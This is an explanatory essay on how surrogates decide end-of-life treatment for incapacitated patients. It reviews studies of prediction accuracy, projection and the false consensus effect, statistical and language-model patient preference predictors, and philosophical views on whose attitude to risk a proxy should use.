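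Batteux and colleagues did not survey the partners, so their data can't show whether the predictions were right. Older people, and people in longer relationships, followed their own predictions more closely when they decided. Those who had discussed the subject felt they knew their partner's wishes better, and those who felt that way were more confident in their decisions, but they followed their predictions no more closely than anyone else.

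A smaller study gives some idea of why people override. In *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* (2020), Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney gave a similar task to 12 couples, mostly in their sixties and together for an average of 41 years, and then interviewed each person alone. The researchers left one couple with very unusual health preferences out of the numerical analysis. The others accepted treatment for their partners at a chance of success about 9 percentage points lower than for themselves.

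In the interviews, nearly all participants said they had tried to do what their partner wanted, although the researchers had taken care not to mention substituted judgment. Several also described other considerations. One woman had accepted much lower odds for her husband because she did not want to lose him, and added, "I'm willing to risk that lower percentage, but I don't think he would." Another participant said she would not want to be the one to refuse. A man said that if his wife asked for endless resuscitation and then developed dementia, he would at some point overrule her. Others thought about how a partner's disability would affect the family, which sometimes led them to choose less treatment.

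So surrogates could tick the same box on the questionnaire out of love, fear of responsibility or a judgement about the patient's best interests. Tunney and Ziegler (2015), in *Toward a Psychology of Surrogate Decision Making*, proposed a theory that sorts such motives by the question the surrogate is answering. A surrogate can ask what the patient would do, what the patient should do, what she would do in the patient's place, or what she herself wants. They predicted that the dominant question depends on the decision and on what other people expect of the surrogate. The interviews suggest that people move between several of these questions while making a single decision.

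Batteux and colleagues think that many of the wrong answers came from misjudging the partner's attitude to risk, rather than what kind of life the partner could bear. Most participants would rather have died than live with severe disability, and knew that their partners felt the same. They found it much harder to judge what odds their partner would accept to avoid dying. One participant would always take a 10% chance of recovery, while another's limit was 50%.

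### When the patient has left instructions

Couples in university studies may be unsure of each other's wishes. Nicholas, Langa and colleagues (2024) removed that uncertainty in some of the scenarios in *How Do Surrogates Make Treatment Decisions for Patients with Dementia?* They surveyed 1,445 American adults about an unconscious 85-year-old whose husband or wife had to choose between life-extending treatment and comfort care. The patient had dementia, was permanently bedridden, or both. Some patients had written an advance directive while healthy, stating the treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. Some directives asked for life-extending treatment and others for comfort care. Other patients had thought about writing one but were unsure what they wanted, or had never considered it.

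The respondents said what the husband or wife *should* choose, and most followed the directive when there was one. When a patient with dementia had asked for life-extending treatment, 27.5% of respondents recommended comfort care anyway. When a bedridden patient with a sound mind had asked for comfort care, 23% recommended life-extending treatment. Fewer than 10% went against the directive when the patient with dementia had asked for comfort care or the bedridden patient had asked for life-extending treatment. Respondents were thus more likely to overrule requests that didn't fit their own views about which lives should be prolonged.

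The respondents had also said what they would want for themselves. The table gives the percentage who recommended life-extending treatment for a patient with dementia, broken down by the respondent's own preference and what the patient had asked for.

| What the respondent would want | Patient asked for comfort care | Patient left no clear wish | Patient asked for life-extending treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
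| Comfort care only | 5% | 11% | 66% |
| Life-extending treatment only if it restored health | 7% | 17% | 69% |
| Life-extending treatment in any case | 16% | 51% | 84% |

The patient's instructions had by far the largest effect. Among respondents who wanted only comfort care for themselves, 5% recommended life-extending treatment for a patient who had refused it and 66% for a patient who had requested it. But whatever the patient's instructions, respondents who wanted more treatment for themselves were more likely to recommend it, and the difference was largest when the patient had left no clear wish. In that case, respondents who would always want life-extending treatment were nearly five times as likely to recommend it as those who wanted only comfort care.

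Respondents who mentioned their own experience of dementia or end-of-life decisions when explaining their answers were less likely to say they would follow the directive of a patient with dementia who had asked for life-extending treatment (47%, compared with 74% of other respondents). Nicholas and colleagues conclude that real surrogates may overrule such patients more often than the survey as a whole suggests.

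The survey has an important limit as evidence of the respondents' own values. They were advising an imaginary husband or wife and were not told which standard applied. Someone who set aside a request for life-extending treatment may have thought that surrogates should follow the best-interests standard for a person with dementia, and she might think so whatever she wanted for herself.

### Surrogates who are not trying to predict

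Some experienced surrogates hold that view. Howard, Rivlin and colleagues interviewed 26 people for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* (2022), each of whom had made at least one medical decision for an incapacitated adult in the previous three years. The interviewers described a computer program, not yet developed, that would estimate a patient's wishes based on the preferences of similar patients, and asked whether the surrogates would use it.

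Most of them liked the idea, but a few said it would be no use to them because they based their decisions on the patient's best interests. Howard and colleagues give inconsistent counts of these few: five in their summary, two in their discussion of people's reasons, and six in their list of themes. On any of these counts they were a minority of a small sample that doctors had put forward, so we can't infer how common the attitude is among surrogates generally.

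The interviewees agreed much more about their own authority. Of the 26, 24 said that the surrogate should decide whether to use the program, even if it made predictions more accurate. They reasoned that the person who is responsible for the decision should also choose the method. Howard and colleagues contrast this with earlier research in which most patients wanted their own preferences to govern their treatment, and preferred more accurate methods to ones that were easier on their families. Some surrogates may also never have learned how they are supposed to decide, since clinicians often give them no guidance or conflicting guidance.

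A surrogate who decides by the patient's best interests isn't predicting what the patient would choose, and her decisions will sometimes differ from the patient's. Researchers who compare only her decisions with the patient's answers would count those differences as inaccurate predictions. If her judgement happens to match the patient's wishes, they would credit her with knowledge she didn't use.

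### What a wrong prediction reveals

A surrogate's mistakes may reveal her own values, because a wrong prediction can't have come from the patient's actual wishes. In *Patient and Surrogate Disagreement in End-of-Life Decisions*, Marks and Arkes (2008) used data on seriously ill hospital patients and their surrogates, keeping only the pairs in which the surrogate had predicted the patient's wishes wrongly. They compared each wrong prediction with what the surrogate wanted for the patient.

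In 144 pairs, the surrogate was wrong about whether the patient wanted doctors to attempt resuscitation, and in 90 of them (62.5%) the wrong prediction matched the surrogate's own wish for the patient. In 294 pairs, the surrogate was wrong about whether the patient cared more about living longer or about relief from pain, and the prediction matched the surrogate's own wish in 260 (88.4%). Inferring surrogates' own wishes from their mistakes is therefore not very reliable for resuscitation, where guessing would have been right about half the time if surrogates' wishes had been evenly divided. It is much more reliable for the choice between longer life and less pain.

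Marks and Arkes interpret the match between surrogates' wishes and their predictions as projection, in which a surrogate's wish shapes her prediction. But the prediction could also shape the wish. A daughter who wrongly believes that her father wants resuscitation may want it for him because she believes he does. Her wish and prediction would then match, but her mistake would show only that she held a false belief and was willing to follow what she thought he wanted. To rule this out, researchers would need to know what she wanted before she formed a view of what he wanted.

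Even when projection caused the error, it reveals only a limited amount about the surrogate's values. Marks and Arkes asked what surrogates wanted for the patient, while the Wisconsin researchers asked what people wanted for themselves. These can differ widely, as they did for the woman who would gamble on her husband's recovery at odds she would refuse for herself. A wrong prediction also doesn't show that the surrogate put her own wishes first, since she may have been trying to report the patient's wishes with little besides her own to guide her.

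Researchers could identify surrogates' mistakes only because the patients were able to answer for themselves. The daughter's father is on a ventilator or about to be, so if she says he would have wanted to go on, an onlooker in the hospital can't tell whether she is right.

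## When your own preference is good evidence about someone else's

A daughter who has no idea what her father would want can treat what she would want in his place as weak evidence, because it is one example of what people want. Researchers who compare surrogates' predictions with patients' answers often count this kind of projection as a source of error, but whether she is wrong to rely on it depends on what else she knows.

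### The false consensus effect

Psychologists have studied projection onto people in general for much longer than projection onto patients. In the best-known experiment, Ross, Greene and House (1977), in *The "False Consensus Effect"*, asked 80 Stanford undergraduates to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read either "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". The students could refuse and still receive credit for taking part. Forty-eight agreed and 32 refused, and each then estimated what percentage of students would agree. The average estimate was 62% among those who had agreed and 33% among those who had refused, so both groups expected most students to choose as they had.

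Ross and colleagues called this the *false consensus effect*. People who make a choice give a higher estimate of how common it is than people who make the opposite choice. The definition compares the two groups' estimates, so the effect can occur even if neither group overestimates. In this case 60% of the students agreed to wear the board, and those who agreed estimated that share almost exactly. The effect also appeared in another of their studies, on everyday tastes and opinions. Students who preferred brown bread guessed that 52.5% of college students did, while students who preferred white bread guessed that 37.4% preferred brown.

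The sandwich-board students also rated the personalities of two people, one who had supposedly agreed to wear the board and one who had refused. Students who had refused drew much stronger conclusions about the person who agreed, while students who had agreed drew slightly stronger conclusions about the person who refused. An onlooker in the hospital who would turn down a ventilator himself may well see the daughter's refusal as common sense and her acceptance as a clue to her character. An onlooker who would want the ventilator might draw the opposite conclusions.

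Some of the false consensus effect comes from people interpreting the same question differently without realising it. *Differential construal and the false consensus effect* (1990) found that the effect was larger for questions that left more room for interpretation. Questions about end-of-life treatment leave a lot of room. If a doctor asks a woman whether her father would accept "serious disability", she may picture a wheelchair when he would have pictured a locked ward. She could then be wrong about his answer even if they have the same values.

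### One observation of what people want

Ross and colleagues thought the false consensus effect was a bias. *The Truly False Consensus Effect* (Krueger and Clement, 1994) divides the argument for this view into two parts. The first is that a person's own answer is only one case, so she should ignore it when she has other information about people. The second is that if estimates depend on the estimator's own answer, some of them must be wrong.

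The psychologist Robyn Dawes replied in 1989 that people can be wrong without reasoning badly. Krueger and Clement illustrate the point with a woman who draws a blue chip from an urn whose contents she doesn't know. Her fiancé draws nothing. She should expect more blue chips in the urn than he does, because she has seen one. Both estimates can be reasonable even though at least one must be wrong. Dawes argued that a person's own preference is like the chip, one observation of what people want.

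We can calculate how much evidence that one observation gives someone who knows nothing else. Suppose the daughter lives in one of 101 towns. In the first, nobody would want comfort care in the father's condition. In the second, 1% of people would, in the third, 2%, and so on up to the last, where everyone would. She doesn't know which town is hers and thinks each equally likely. Before she considers her own preference, she should think there is a 50% chance that a stranger in her town would want comfort care.

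But she wants comfort care herself, which makes some towns more likely than others. She can't live in the first town, and she is twice as likely to live in the town where 80% want comfort care as in the one where 40% do. If she weights every town in this way, the chance that a stranger wants comfort care rises to 67%. If the share *p* can take any value between 0 and 1, instead of moving in steps of 1%, the answer is exactly two-thirds:

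chance that a stranger agrees = ∫*p*² d*p* ÷ ∫*p* d*p* = (1/3) ÷ (1/2) = 2/3

The integral in the numerator is the chance that two people both want comfort care, and the one in the denominator is the chance that one person does. If the daughter had wanted the ventilator, she would have concluded by the same reasoning that a stranger has only a one-third chance of wanting comfort care.

So two people who start with the same complete ignorance should end up 33 percentage points apart. The sandwich-board students were 29 points apart, at 62% and 33%, close to the calculated gap. They surely knew something about their fellow students besides their own choice, and the similar gap doesn't show that they reasoned this way. Still, the difference between the two groups isn't enough to show that either was biased.

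Krueger and Clement credit a 1987 paper by Hoch with another argument for projection, which concerns many questions at once. Suppose that 70% of filmgoers like actor A, 70% like B, 30% like C and 30% like D, and that liking one has no bearing on liking another. About 65% of filmgoers will then have tastes that match the actors' popularity at least roughly, and only 8% will have tastes that run against it. A filmgoer who assumes that other people share her tastes will therefore usually rank the actors better than chance, although she will be wrong about any actor on whom she is in the minority and doesn't know which actors those are.

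### Giving yourself too much weight

A person's own preference should count for less as she learns about other people's. If she knows the preferences of *n* people, including herself, and *k* of them want comfort care, the calculation with the towns gives a chance of (*k* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2) that the next person wants it too. If she knows only that she wants comfort care herself, the chance is 2/3. If she then learns that a randomly chosen person wants the ventilator, it falls to 2/4, because the two preferences cancel out.

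Krueger and Clement tested whether people adjust like this. They asked 97 students at Brown University whether they agreed with the statement "Criticism or scolding hurts me terribly". Each student also saw another person's answer, supposedly drawn at random from earlier participants, and then estimated what percentage of people would agree.

| Student's own answer | Other person's answer | Students' average estimate | Formula, starting from ignorance |
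|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | Agree | 71% | 75% |
| Agree | Disagree | 59% | 50% |
| Disagree | Agree | 47% | 50% |
| Disagree | Disagree | 40% | 25% |

The formula's exact percentages depend on assuming that every share was equally likely beforehand, which is doubtful for this statement. But the two middle rows should match each other regardless of what the students believed beforehand, since each contains one "agree" and one "disagree". They differed by about 12 points. A student's own answer moved the estimate by 21 points and a stranger's by less than 10, so the students gave their own answer more than twice the weight of a stranger's.

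In a further experiment, students still leaned towards their own answers after learning that 20 randomly chosen people had all answered alike. Under the formula, a student's own answer should move her estimate by only about 4 points after such a sample. Warning students about the bias did not help, and neither did showing them the correct percentage after each estimate.

Krueger and Clement also found evidence in favour of projection. They asked 122 students to estimate agreement with 40 statements from a personality questionnaire. The estimates were only slightly accurate, correlating at 0.07 with actual agreement. That correlation fell to about zero when the researchers statistically removed the influence of the students' own answers, so all of the students' accuracy had come from projection. But students whose answers were typical of the population projected no more than students whose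 answers were unusual, apparently because they couldn't tell how well their own answers represented other people's.

According to the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, the false consensus effect is much stronger among people with minority preferences than among people in the majority. A daughter with uncommon views about ventilators is therefore especially likely to overestimate how many people share them.

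### When the majority is known

Now suppose the daughter has read a reliable survey showing that 80% of people in her father's condition would want comfort care and 20% would want the ventilator. She knows nothing about his own wishes.

She could still copy her own preference. If she and her father are like two people picked at random, the chance that both want comfort care is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the chance that both want the ventilator is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Surrogates who copied their own preference would therefore be right 68% of the time, compared with 80% for surrogates who always predicted comfort care.

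The 68% happens to equal the average accuracy in the review of surrogate studies. The calculation shows how surrogates could reach that figure without any personal knowledge of the patient, but not that they did. The majorities differed between scenarios, and surrogates who knew some patients well and badly misjudged others could have produced the same average.

Assuming that someone shares your preference is less accurate than following a known majority, unless people are evenly split or unanimous. If a share *p* of people hold the majority view, the loss in accuracy is (1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1), which for 80% is 0.2 × 0.6, or 12 percentage points. If the daughter knows the majority view, projecting her own preference is an error because she ignores better information.

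However, the majority rule is wrong about every patient who wants the ventilator, and only about them. Surrogates who assume the patient wants what they would want are right about one in five of these patients. A patient with unusual wishes would do better with a surrogate who guesses from her own preference, and better still with one who shares his views.

A real daughter may share her father's preferences because he passed on his religion or his fear of hospitals. If relatives resemble each other, a father who assumes his daughter wants what he wants will be right more than 68% of the time, but he will beat the majority rule only if they agree in more than 80% of cases. In the Wisconsin survey of married couples, graduates who assumed their spouse wanted what they wanted would have done little or no better than by choosing the majority answer, even after decades of marriage.

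### Predictions from other people's preferences

Shalowitz and colleagues built a rule of this kind and compared it with human surrogates. The rule predicted that a patient would want treatment if it offered at least a 1% chance of keeping or regaining the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. They based the rule on surveys suggesting that most Americans would not want to be kept alive if they were permanently unable to reason, remember or communicate. In one survey, 75% of 1,311 adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. The 1% threshold came from other data suggesting that many people would want life-saving treatment for even a 1% chance of a state they found acceptable.

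They applied the rule to scenarios from earlier studies in which surrogates had also made predictions. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases and the surrogates in 78.4%. The researchers think the surrogates did better here than their overall accuracy of 68% because these scenarios were easier, with many involving familiar situations such as a coma or the patient's current health.

The comparison is fair in one important respect, because the rule and the surrogates faced the same scenarios. It is weaker in another, because many scenarios described the patient's chances only in words, such as "unlikely", and the researchers had the rule predict refusal if the description was negative and acceptance if it was positive. Still, the rule did as well as people the patients knew, even though it used no information about any patient, not even age or religion.

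Annette Rid and David Wendler later proposed a *patient preference predictor*, which would use surveys of how treatment preferences vary with characteristics like age and sex. A Swiss study with 1,811 participants has since used machine learning, in which a program finds these patterns itself. The model's developers report an average accuracy of up to 70.6%, which they describe as on a par with or better than typical published estimates for human surrogates (quoted in Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, 2026).

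That comparison is much looser than the one between the 2007 rule and surrogates, because the published estimates come from other patients answering other questions. Surrogates' accuracy went from 68% to 78% when the scenarios changed, so a difference of two or three points between separate studies can't show which method is better. Any predictor should also have to beat the simplest possible guess.

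*Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026), a preprint from August, shows how much that last requirement matters. It re-examines an attempt to imitate individual people by giving a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, detailed records of each person. People don't always repeat their own earlier answers, so researchers often report accuracy as a percentage of how well people reproduce those answers. The language model sounded individual but scored 89.0% on this measure, while giving everyone the average answer to each question scored 92.6%.

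### A model of one patient

Critics of population-based prediction also argue that a decision based on what similar people want doesn't respect the patient, even if it turns out to be right, because it isn't based on his own values. In response, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, proposed a system called the P4. It would be a language model fine-tuned (trained further) on text by or about the individual patient, such as emails, medical records and interviews.

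Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that if a patient's records contain evidence of his wishes on the matter, the family should read that evidence directly, with its date and context. If the records contain no such evidence, the model fills the gap with patterns learned from other people's writing, and its prediction is a population-based guess that looks personal.

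Marchegiani gives the example of Alice, who is unconscious after a car crash and would be paralysed if she survived. For most of her life Alice belonged to a church that considered it a sin to withdraw life support from paralysed people, and she often said she agreed. Recently she had told a close friend she had doubts, but she still repeated the old view to her family for fear of being judged. Marchegiani argues that a fine-tuned model would probably repeat the view Alice expressed most often. She proposes instead that software search Alice's messages and show the relevant ones word for word, both for and against treatment.

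Earp and colleagues accept that a model might fall back on its general training, but think this is a technical problem that better fine-tuning could solve. They also think a model's output could include reasons for a family to check, such as an email in which a man said he would never want to live like a friend's father after a stroke. Marchegiani objects to this kind of claim because nobody can reliably trace a fine-tuned model's output to a particular message with present methods. Her objection seems right for cases like the email, where a search would find the same evidence and show where it came from.

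The dilemma is less convincing when the evidence is weak and scattered. A father may never have mentioned ventilators but have left thirty years of letters about independence, pain and his faith. No single letter settles the question, and a search might return forty passages that support different choices. A statistical model might weigh them better than a tired family could, but experiments have not settled whether it would. Earp and colleagues cite a study in which language models given long interviews with 1,052 people matched their survey answers at about 85% of the rate at which those people matched themselves two weeks later. They suggest that 85% accuracy in medicine would be much better than most surrogates manage. But the study's 85% is relative to people's own consistency, so if people repeated 90% of their answers, such a model would match only about 77% of them. Marchegiani adds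 that the models in that study could use the whole interview when answering, which is easier than recalling it after fine-tuning.

Searching doesn't remove the chooser's values either. Marchegiani imagines search results in which Alice says she would hate to live "hooked up to machines" and also that pulling the plug would be terrible "if there's still hope". Marchegiani counts it as a strength that the family has to weigh such statements. But weighing them also makes it easy for a relative who dreads machines, or one who can't give up hope, to find her own view in Alice's words.

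The moral objection to using statistics to decide for someone also seems to apply to human surrogates. A daughter who infers her father's preference from her own is making a population-based prediction from a sample of one. If it is disrespectful to decide for him by the preferences of a thousand people like him, it is hard to see why deciding by hers alone would be more respectful, unless the family tie itself matters or she resembles him more than they do.

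In *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026) grant for the sake of argument the complaint that predictors rely on impersonal information and so shouldn't be used for substituted judgment. They argue that predictors could still make best-interests decisions, which are common in intensive care, faster, more accurate and more consistent. These decisions are a sensible place to try predictors, but doing so assumes that what most similar patients want is a good guide to what is good for this one. A daughter applying the best-interests standard could reasonably reject that assumption.

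### What a sincere guess gives away

Earp and colleagues suggest that a predictor might also help expose surrogates' own motives. If a daughter insists on a treatment that the predictor indicates her father would refuse, the doctors could ask her why, and they might learn that her own feelings or finances are involved.

Suppose 100 daughters must each choose between comfort care and a ventilator for an unconscious father. Among both the fathers and the daughters, 80% would want comfort care for themselves and the rest would want the ventilator. A daughter's preference is no more likely to match her father's than a stranger's is. All the daughters are trying to choose what their father would have chosen. Half know what he wants and follow it. The other half don't know, so they assume he wants what they would want.

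Among the 50 who know, 40 refuse the ventilator and 10 accept it. The 50 who guess follow their own preferences and split the same way, so 20 daughters accept in total. The 10 who accepted by guessing all want the ventilator for themselves, as do 2 of the 10 who knew, since one in five people does. That makes 12 of the 20, or 60%. An onlooker who sees a daughter accept the ventilator should raise their estimate of the chance that she would want it herself from 20% to 60%.

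He learns much less from a refusal. Of the 80 daughters who refuse, 72 (90%) would want comfort care for themselves, compared with 80% of all daughters. The uncommon choice reveals more because fewer fathers wanted it, so the daughter's own preference is more likely to explain it.

A predictor based only on the survey would have recommended comfort care for every father. All 20 daughters who accepted the ventilator would have disagreed with it, and 12 of them would have been right. Ten of the 20 knew something about their father that the survey couldn't contain. The other 10 guessed, and 2 of them would have been right by luck, since one father in five wants the ventilator. A doctor who took disagreement with the predictor as a sign of selfishness would be mistaken about all 20, because even the 8 who were wrong had guessed in good faith.

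If the daughters who had no idea of their father's wishes followed the survey, they would all refuse. Only the 10 who knew that their father wanted the ventilator would accept, and 2 of them (20%) would want it for themselves. An acceptance would then be no evidence of a daughter's own preference. Without a survey, a daughter who asked herself what most people would want might not get the same result, because the students with the sandwich boards asked themselves that question too, and each group answered with its own choice.

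## Whose attitude to risk a proxy should use, and whose it does use

A proxy who knows exactly how her principal ranks the possible outcomes may still not know what to choose for him, because she often can't be sure which outcome a choice will bring. In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), the philosopher Johanna Thoma describes a patient with a life-threatening condition and two possible treatments. One will certainly shorten his life by 2 years. The other has a 10% chance of shortening it by 18 years and a 90% chance of not shortening it at all. Neither affects the quality of his life, and he values each of his remaining years equally.

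On average, the gamble loses 0.1 × 18 = 1.8 years, which is less than 2. A *risk-neutral* person, who cares only about the average, would take it. But many people would rather give up two years than run a one-in-ten risk of losing 18, and that doesn't seem unreasonable either. Thoma reports that a growing number of decision theorists accept both choices as rational. If they are right, a proxy could know every probability and how the patient values his years, and still not know which treatment he would choose. She would also need to know his attitude to risk, and if she doesn't share it, she has to decide whose to use.

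### Giving extra weight to the worst case

The standard theory of rational choice under risk, *expected utility theory*, requires a person to multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results, and pick the option with the highest total. On this theory, a patient should refuse the gamble if he thinks losing 18 years is more than ten times as bad as losing 2. If he values every year equally, losing 18 is only nine times as bad, and he should accept. Some theorists include his dislike of risk in the utility numbers, but then the numbers no longer measure only how much he values each outcome.

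The philosopher Lara Buchak keeps the two apart with *risk-weighted expected utility*. A person starts from the worst outcome, as if it were guaranteed, and adds the possible improvement on it, multiplied by a weight. The weight depends on the probability of the improvement but need not equal it. For a gamble with two outcomes:

value = worst outcome + *r*(chance of the better outcome) × (better outcome − worst outcome)

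The *risk function*, *r*, turns a probability into a weight between 0 and 1. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the formula gives the ordinary average. A cautious person might have *r*(*p*) = *p*², which gives every uncertain improvement less weight than its probability. The two functions give these values for the treatments, in years of life:

| | Certain loss | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral, *r*(*p*) = *p* | −2 | −18 + 0.9 × 18 = −1.8 |
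| Cautious, *r*(*p*) = *p*² | −2 | −18 + 0.81 × 18 = −3.42 |

The cautious person therefore accepts the certain loss. Squaring the 90% chance gives 0.81, the chance that the gamble would go well twice in a row, so she values it as if she had to take it twice and keep the worse result. A much less cautious person would also refuse, since anyone who gives the 90% chance a weight below about 0.889 will prefer to lose the two years.

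*Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen 2022) uses a puzzle from the economist Maurice Allais to illustrate the appeal of Buchak's theory. Most people would rather have $1 million for certain than a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Under the standard theory, no utilities fit both preferences. If getting nothing has zero utility, the first preference implies that 11% of the utility of $1 million exceeds 10% of the utility of $5 million, and the second implies the opposite. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², Buchak's theory allows both preferences for anyone who values $5 million between about 1.2 and 3 times as much as $1 million.

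### Three answers

Suppose the proxy would take the gamble herself but knows that the patient would refuse it. Thoma distinguishes three views about what she should do. On the *permissive* view, she may use any reasonable attitude to risk, including her own. On the *required* view, everyone choosing for others must use one particular attitude, such as risk neutrality or great caution. On the *deferential* view, she must use the patient's attitude, or her best guess at it.

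To learn about a proxy from her choice, an onlooker needs to know whose attitude to risk she thinks she may or must use. Her choice may well express her own attitude if she thinks she may use it, but if she thinks she must defer to the patient or follow a fixed rule, the caution in her choice comes from the patient or the rule.

Buchak thinks a proxy who knows the patient's attitude to risk should use it. Makins (2023), in *Patients, doctors and risk attitudes*, argues that doctors should do the same. Most people already accept that doctors should defer to patients about how good or bad each outcome would be, and Makins gives two reasons for this. Patients have a right to run their own lives, and what patients prefer is either what is good for them or good evidence of it. Makins thinks both reasons apply equally to attitudes to risk, since patients also have preferences about the risks they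 run. Doctors don't seem to defer in this way, though. Makins cites several studies in which doctors' own attitudes to risk affected the treatment they gave.

One objection to using the patient's attitude to risk is that it may be only a habit of decision-making, like indecisiveness, and nobody expects a doctor to agonise over a choice because the patient would. Another is that some people dislike their own attitude. A man who always plays safe may wish he didn't, because he knows he has missed things he wanted by being cautious. It would be odd for a doctor to imitate a timidity that the patient regrets.

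Makins answers both objections by asking doctors to defer to the attitude the patient would endorse on reflection, which may differ from the one the patient shows. Even if an attitude to risk is not a desire, people can have desires about it. The answer seems right, but it makes a proxy's choices harder to interpret. A daughter who accepts a gamble that her father would have refused might be imposing her own boldness on him, or she might know that he always wished he were bolder.

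Thoma thinks the case for deferring to people's attitudes to risk depends on whether they care about risk for its own sake. Suppose a doctor takes a gamble that the patient would have refused, and the patient is lucky and loses no years of life. If the patient was cautious only because he wanted to live as long as possible, he got everything he wanted. If he valued safety in itself, the doctor deprived him of something even though the gamble succeeded, and whatever reasons the doctor has to respect his other values apply to this value too.

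Buchak believes that attitudes to risk are ways of pursuing goals, not goals in themselves, which makes it harder for her to argue that a proxy should defer to the attitude of the person he represents. She and a colleague have compared these attitudes to plans or resolutions, which might deserve respect. But Thoma doubts that one person's resolutions bind his proxy, and adds that a cautious person might not mind, or might even like, a more daring representative.

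### Caution on someone else's behalf

The philosopher Luc Bovens defends a version of the permissive view. He thinks a person may reasonably choose more conservatively for others than they would for themselves, even if they are fully informed and perfectly rational. The proxy will feel responsible if things go badly, and may say that she can't let that happen on her watch.

Thoma points out a difficulty with this defence. If what matters is how bad the proxy would feel, then she is no longer choosing purely for the patient, because she is also weighing her own distress. So Bovens must mean that her feelings are a sign that the attitude to risk is hers to choose. But then it isn't clear why she may be more cautious than the patient but not bolder. A proxy for someone in a desperate situation could feel just as strongly that she can't let him miss his only chance of a decent life on her watch.

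When a proxy doesn't know the patient's attitude to risk, Buchak requires the proxy to use the most cautious reasonable one. In her example, an acquaintance has either a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would completely cure a spasm but cause intense pain in a pulled muscle. Ice would leave him in moderate pain if he has a spasm and mild pain if he has a pulled muscle. If we don't know how he feels about risk, Buchak thinks we should use ice unless a pulled muscle is very unlikely.

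Mogensen quotes Buchak's estimate that a person can reasonably care about the worse half of the possible outcomes about five times as much as the better half, but not much more. At that limit, a 50% chance of improvement gets a weight of one-sixth. If we extend the limit to other probabilities with a function of the same shape as *p*², the treatment gamble becomes as bad as losing about 4.3 years for certain. So a proxy who follows Buchak's rule for a stranger would have him give up four years of life to avoid a gamble that shortens his life by 1.8 years on average.

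Buchak defends the rule by saying that a reasonable person could fault a proxy for being too bold, but not for being too cautious within these limits. Thoma notes that Buchak's 2017 paper doesn't explain this asymmetry, and the example makes it look doubtful. A patient who learned that his proxy had given up four years of his life to avoid a one-in-ten risk would seem to have grounds for complaint. Hecht argues that boldness is permissible when a gamble could lift someone above the threshold of a minimally decent life. Jonker thinks the vulnerability of people below that threshold is a reason for extra caution.

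A more recent argument for caution rests on comparing a risky choice for one person to a choice about how to distribute benefits among several people. Of ten possible future versions of the patient, one would lose 18 years under the gamble and the other nine would lose nothing. Under the safe treatment, all ten would lose two years. If they were ten different people, many of us would prefer to spread the loss, even though the total would be 20 years instead of 18. Someone who wants to protect the worst-off person in a group may therefore want to protect the patient's worst-off possible self.

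Buchak (2026) develops this comparison in a July talk, arguing that the two problems are tightly connected and that one framework can govern risk-taking for others, whether or not we know their attitudes. Any such framework has to deal with an objection that Thoma raised against the earlier version. If concern for the worst-off possible self justifies caution when we don't know the patient's attitude, it should also justify caution when we know he likes risk, and then we would have to overrule him. The comparison also looks weaker because only one of the ten selves will ever exist. Nine people who each lose two years to help a tenth have made a sacrifice for someone else, but the patient hasn't, and he may be entitled to decide whether avoiding the worst outcome is worth losing two years in the other nine cases.

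### How people choose risks for others

Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?*, combined 78 comparisons between the risks people take for themselves and the risks they take for others. The comparisons came from 49 studies with 7,576 participants. On average, people took almost exactly the same risks for others as for themselves, with a difference of 0.009 standard deviations.

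This average combined differences in opposite directions. People took less risk for others than for themselves in medical decisions (by 0.27 standard deviations) and more in decisions about friendship and romance (by 0.55). Financial decisions, which supplied 54 of the 78 comparisons, showed no overall difference, but people took less risk for others when they could only lose money (by 0.26). When they could only win, they took slightly more (by 0.16), though that result fell just short of statistical significance.

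These results may not apply outside the laboratory, because nearly all the financial studies involved small sums and the medical and social decisions were all imaginary. All the studies of friendship and romance used or adapted scenarios from a single earlier experiment. Batteux and colleagues' figures also don't support their suggestion that people take less medical risk for those close to them than for strangers. The gap between choices for oneself and for others was about as large for strangers as for close relations, and the estimate for strangers rests on only four comparisons.

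Whether the medical result shows people taking more or less risk for others also depends on which option counts as risky. The British couples who accepted treatment at worse odds for their partners than for themselves were taking more risk on their partners' behalf, but a spouse who just wanted to keep a partner alive would have made the same choice.

According to Thoma, a review of the same kind of research, *Decision making for others involving risk* (Polman and Wu, 2020), found that people's choices for others were largely unrelated to their predictions of what those others would choose. If most people were trying to defer to others' attitudes, their choices should follow their predictions. People also did not consistently apply the attitude they used for themselves. Thoma observes that only the permissive view avoids the conclusion that people regularly fail in their obligations when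 they take risks for others. But that is a weak reason to accept that view, since people may well fail. Predictions probably matter more when the proxy knows the other person well and the stakes are high, as in the British study of end-of-life choices.

### What society approves of

*I can take the risk, but you should be safe* (Stone, Choi and colleagues, 2013) suggests why predictions of another person's choice differ from choices made for that person. In the experiment, 270 American students considered twelve everyday dilemmas. Eight concerned physical safety, such as whether to stay in an aeroplane seat next to someone with flu or accept a ride from a drunk taxi driver, and four concerned romance, such as whether to ask an attractive stranger to dance. One group chose for themselves. Another thought of a friend with similar values and chose for that friend, who had supposedly asked them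 to decide. A third predicted what such a friend would choose. The table shows how often each group picked the riskier option.

| | For themselves | Prediction of a friend's choice | For a friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical safety | 30.5% | 32.4% | 18.0% |
| Romance | 54.9% | 53.1% | 77.2% |

The students predicted that their friends would make much the same choices as they would, yet they chose more safety and more romantic adventure for their friends than for themselves. About half would have stayed next to the passenger with flu, but only 16% would have let a friend stay there.

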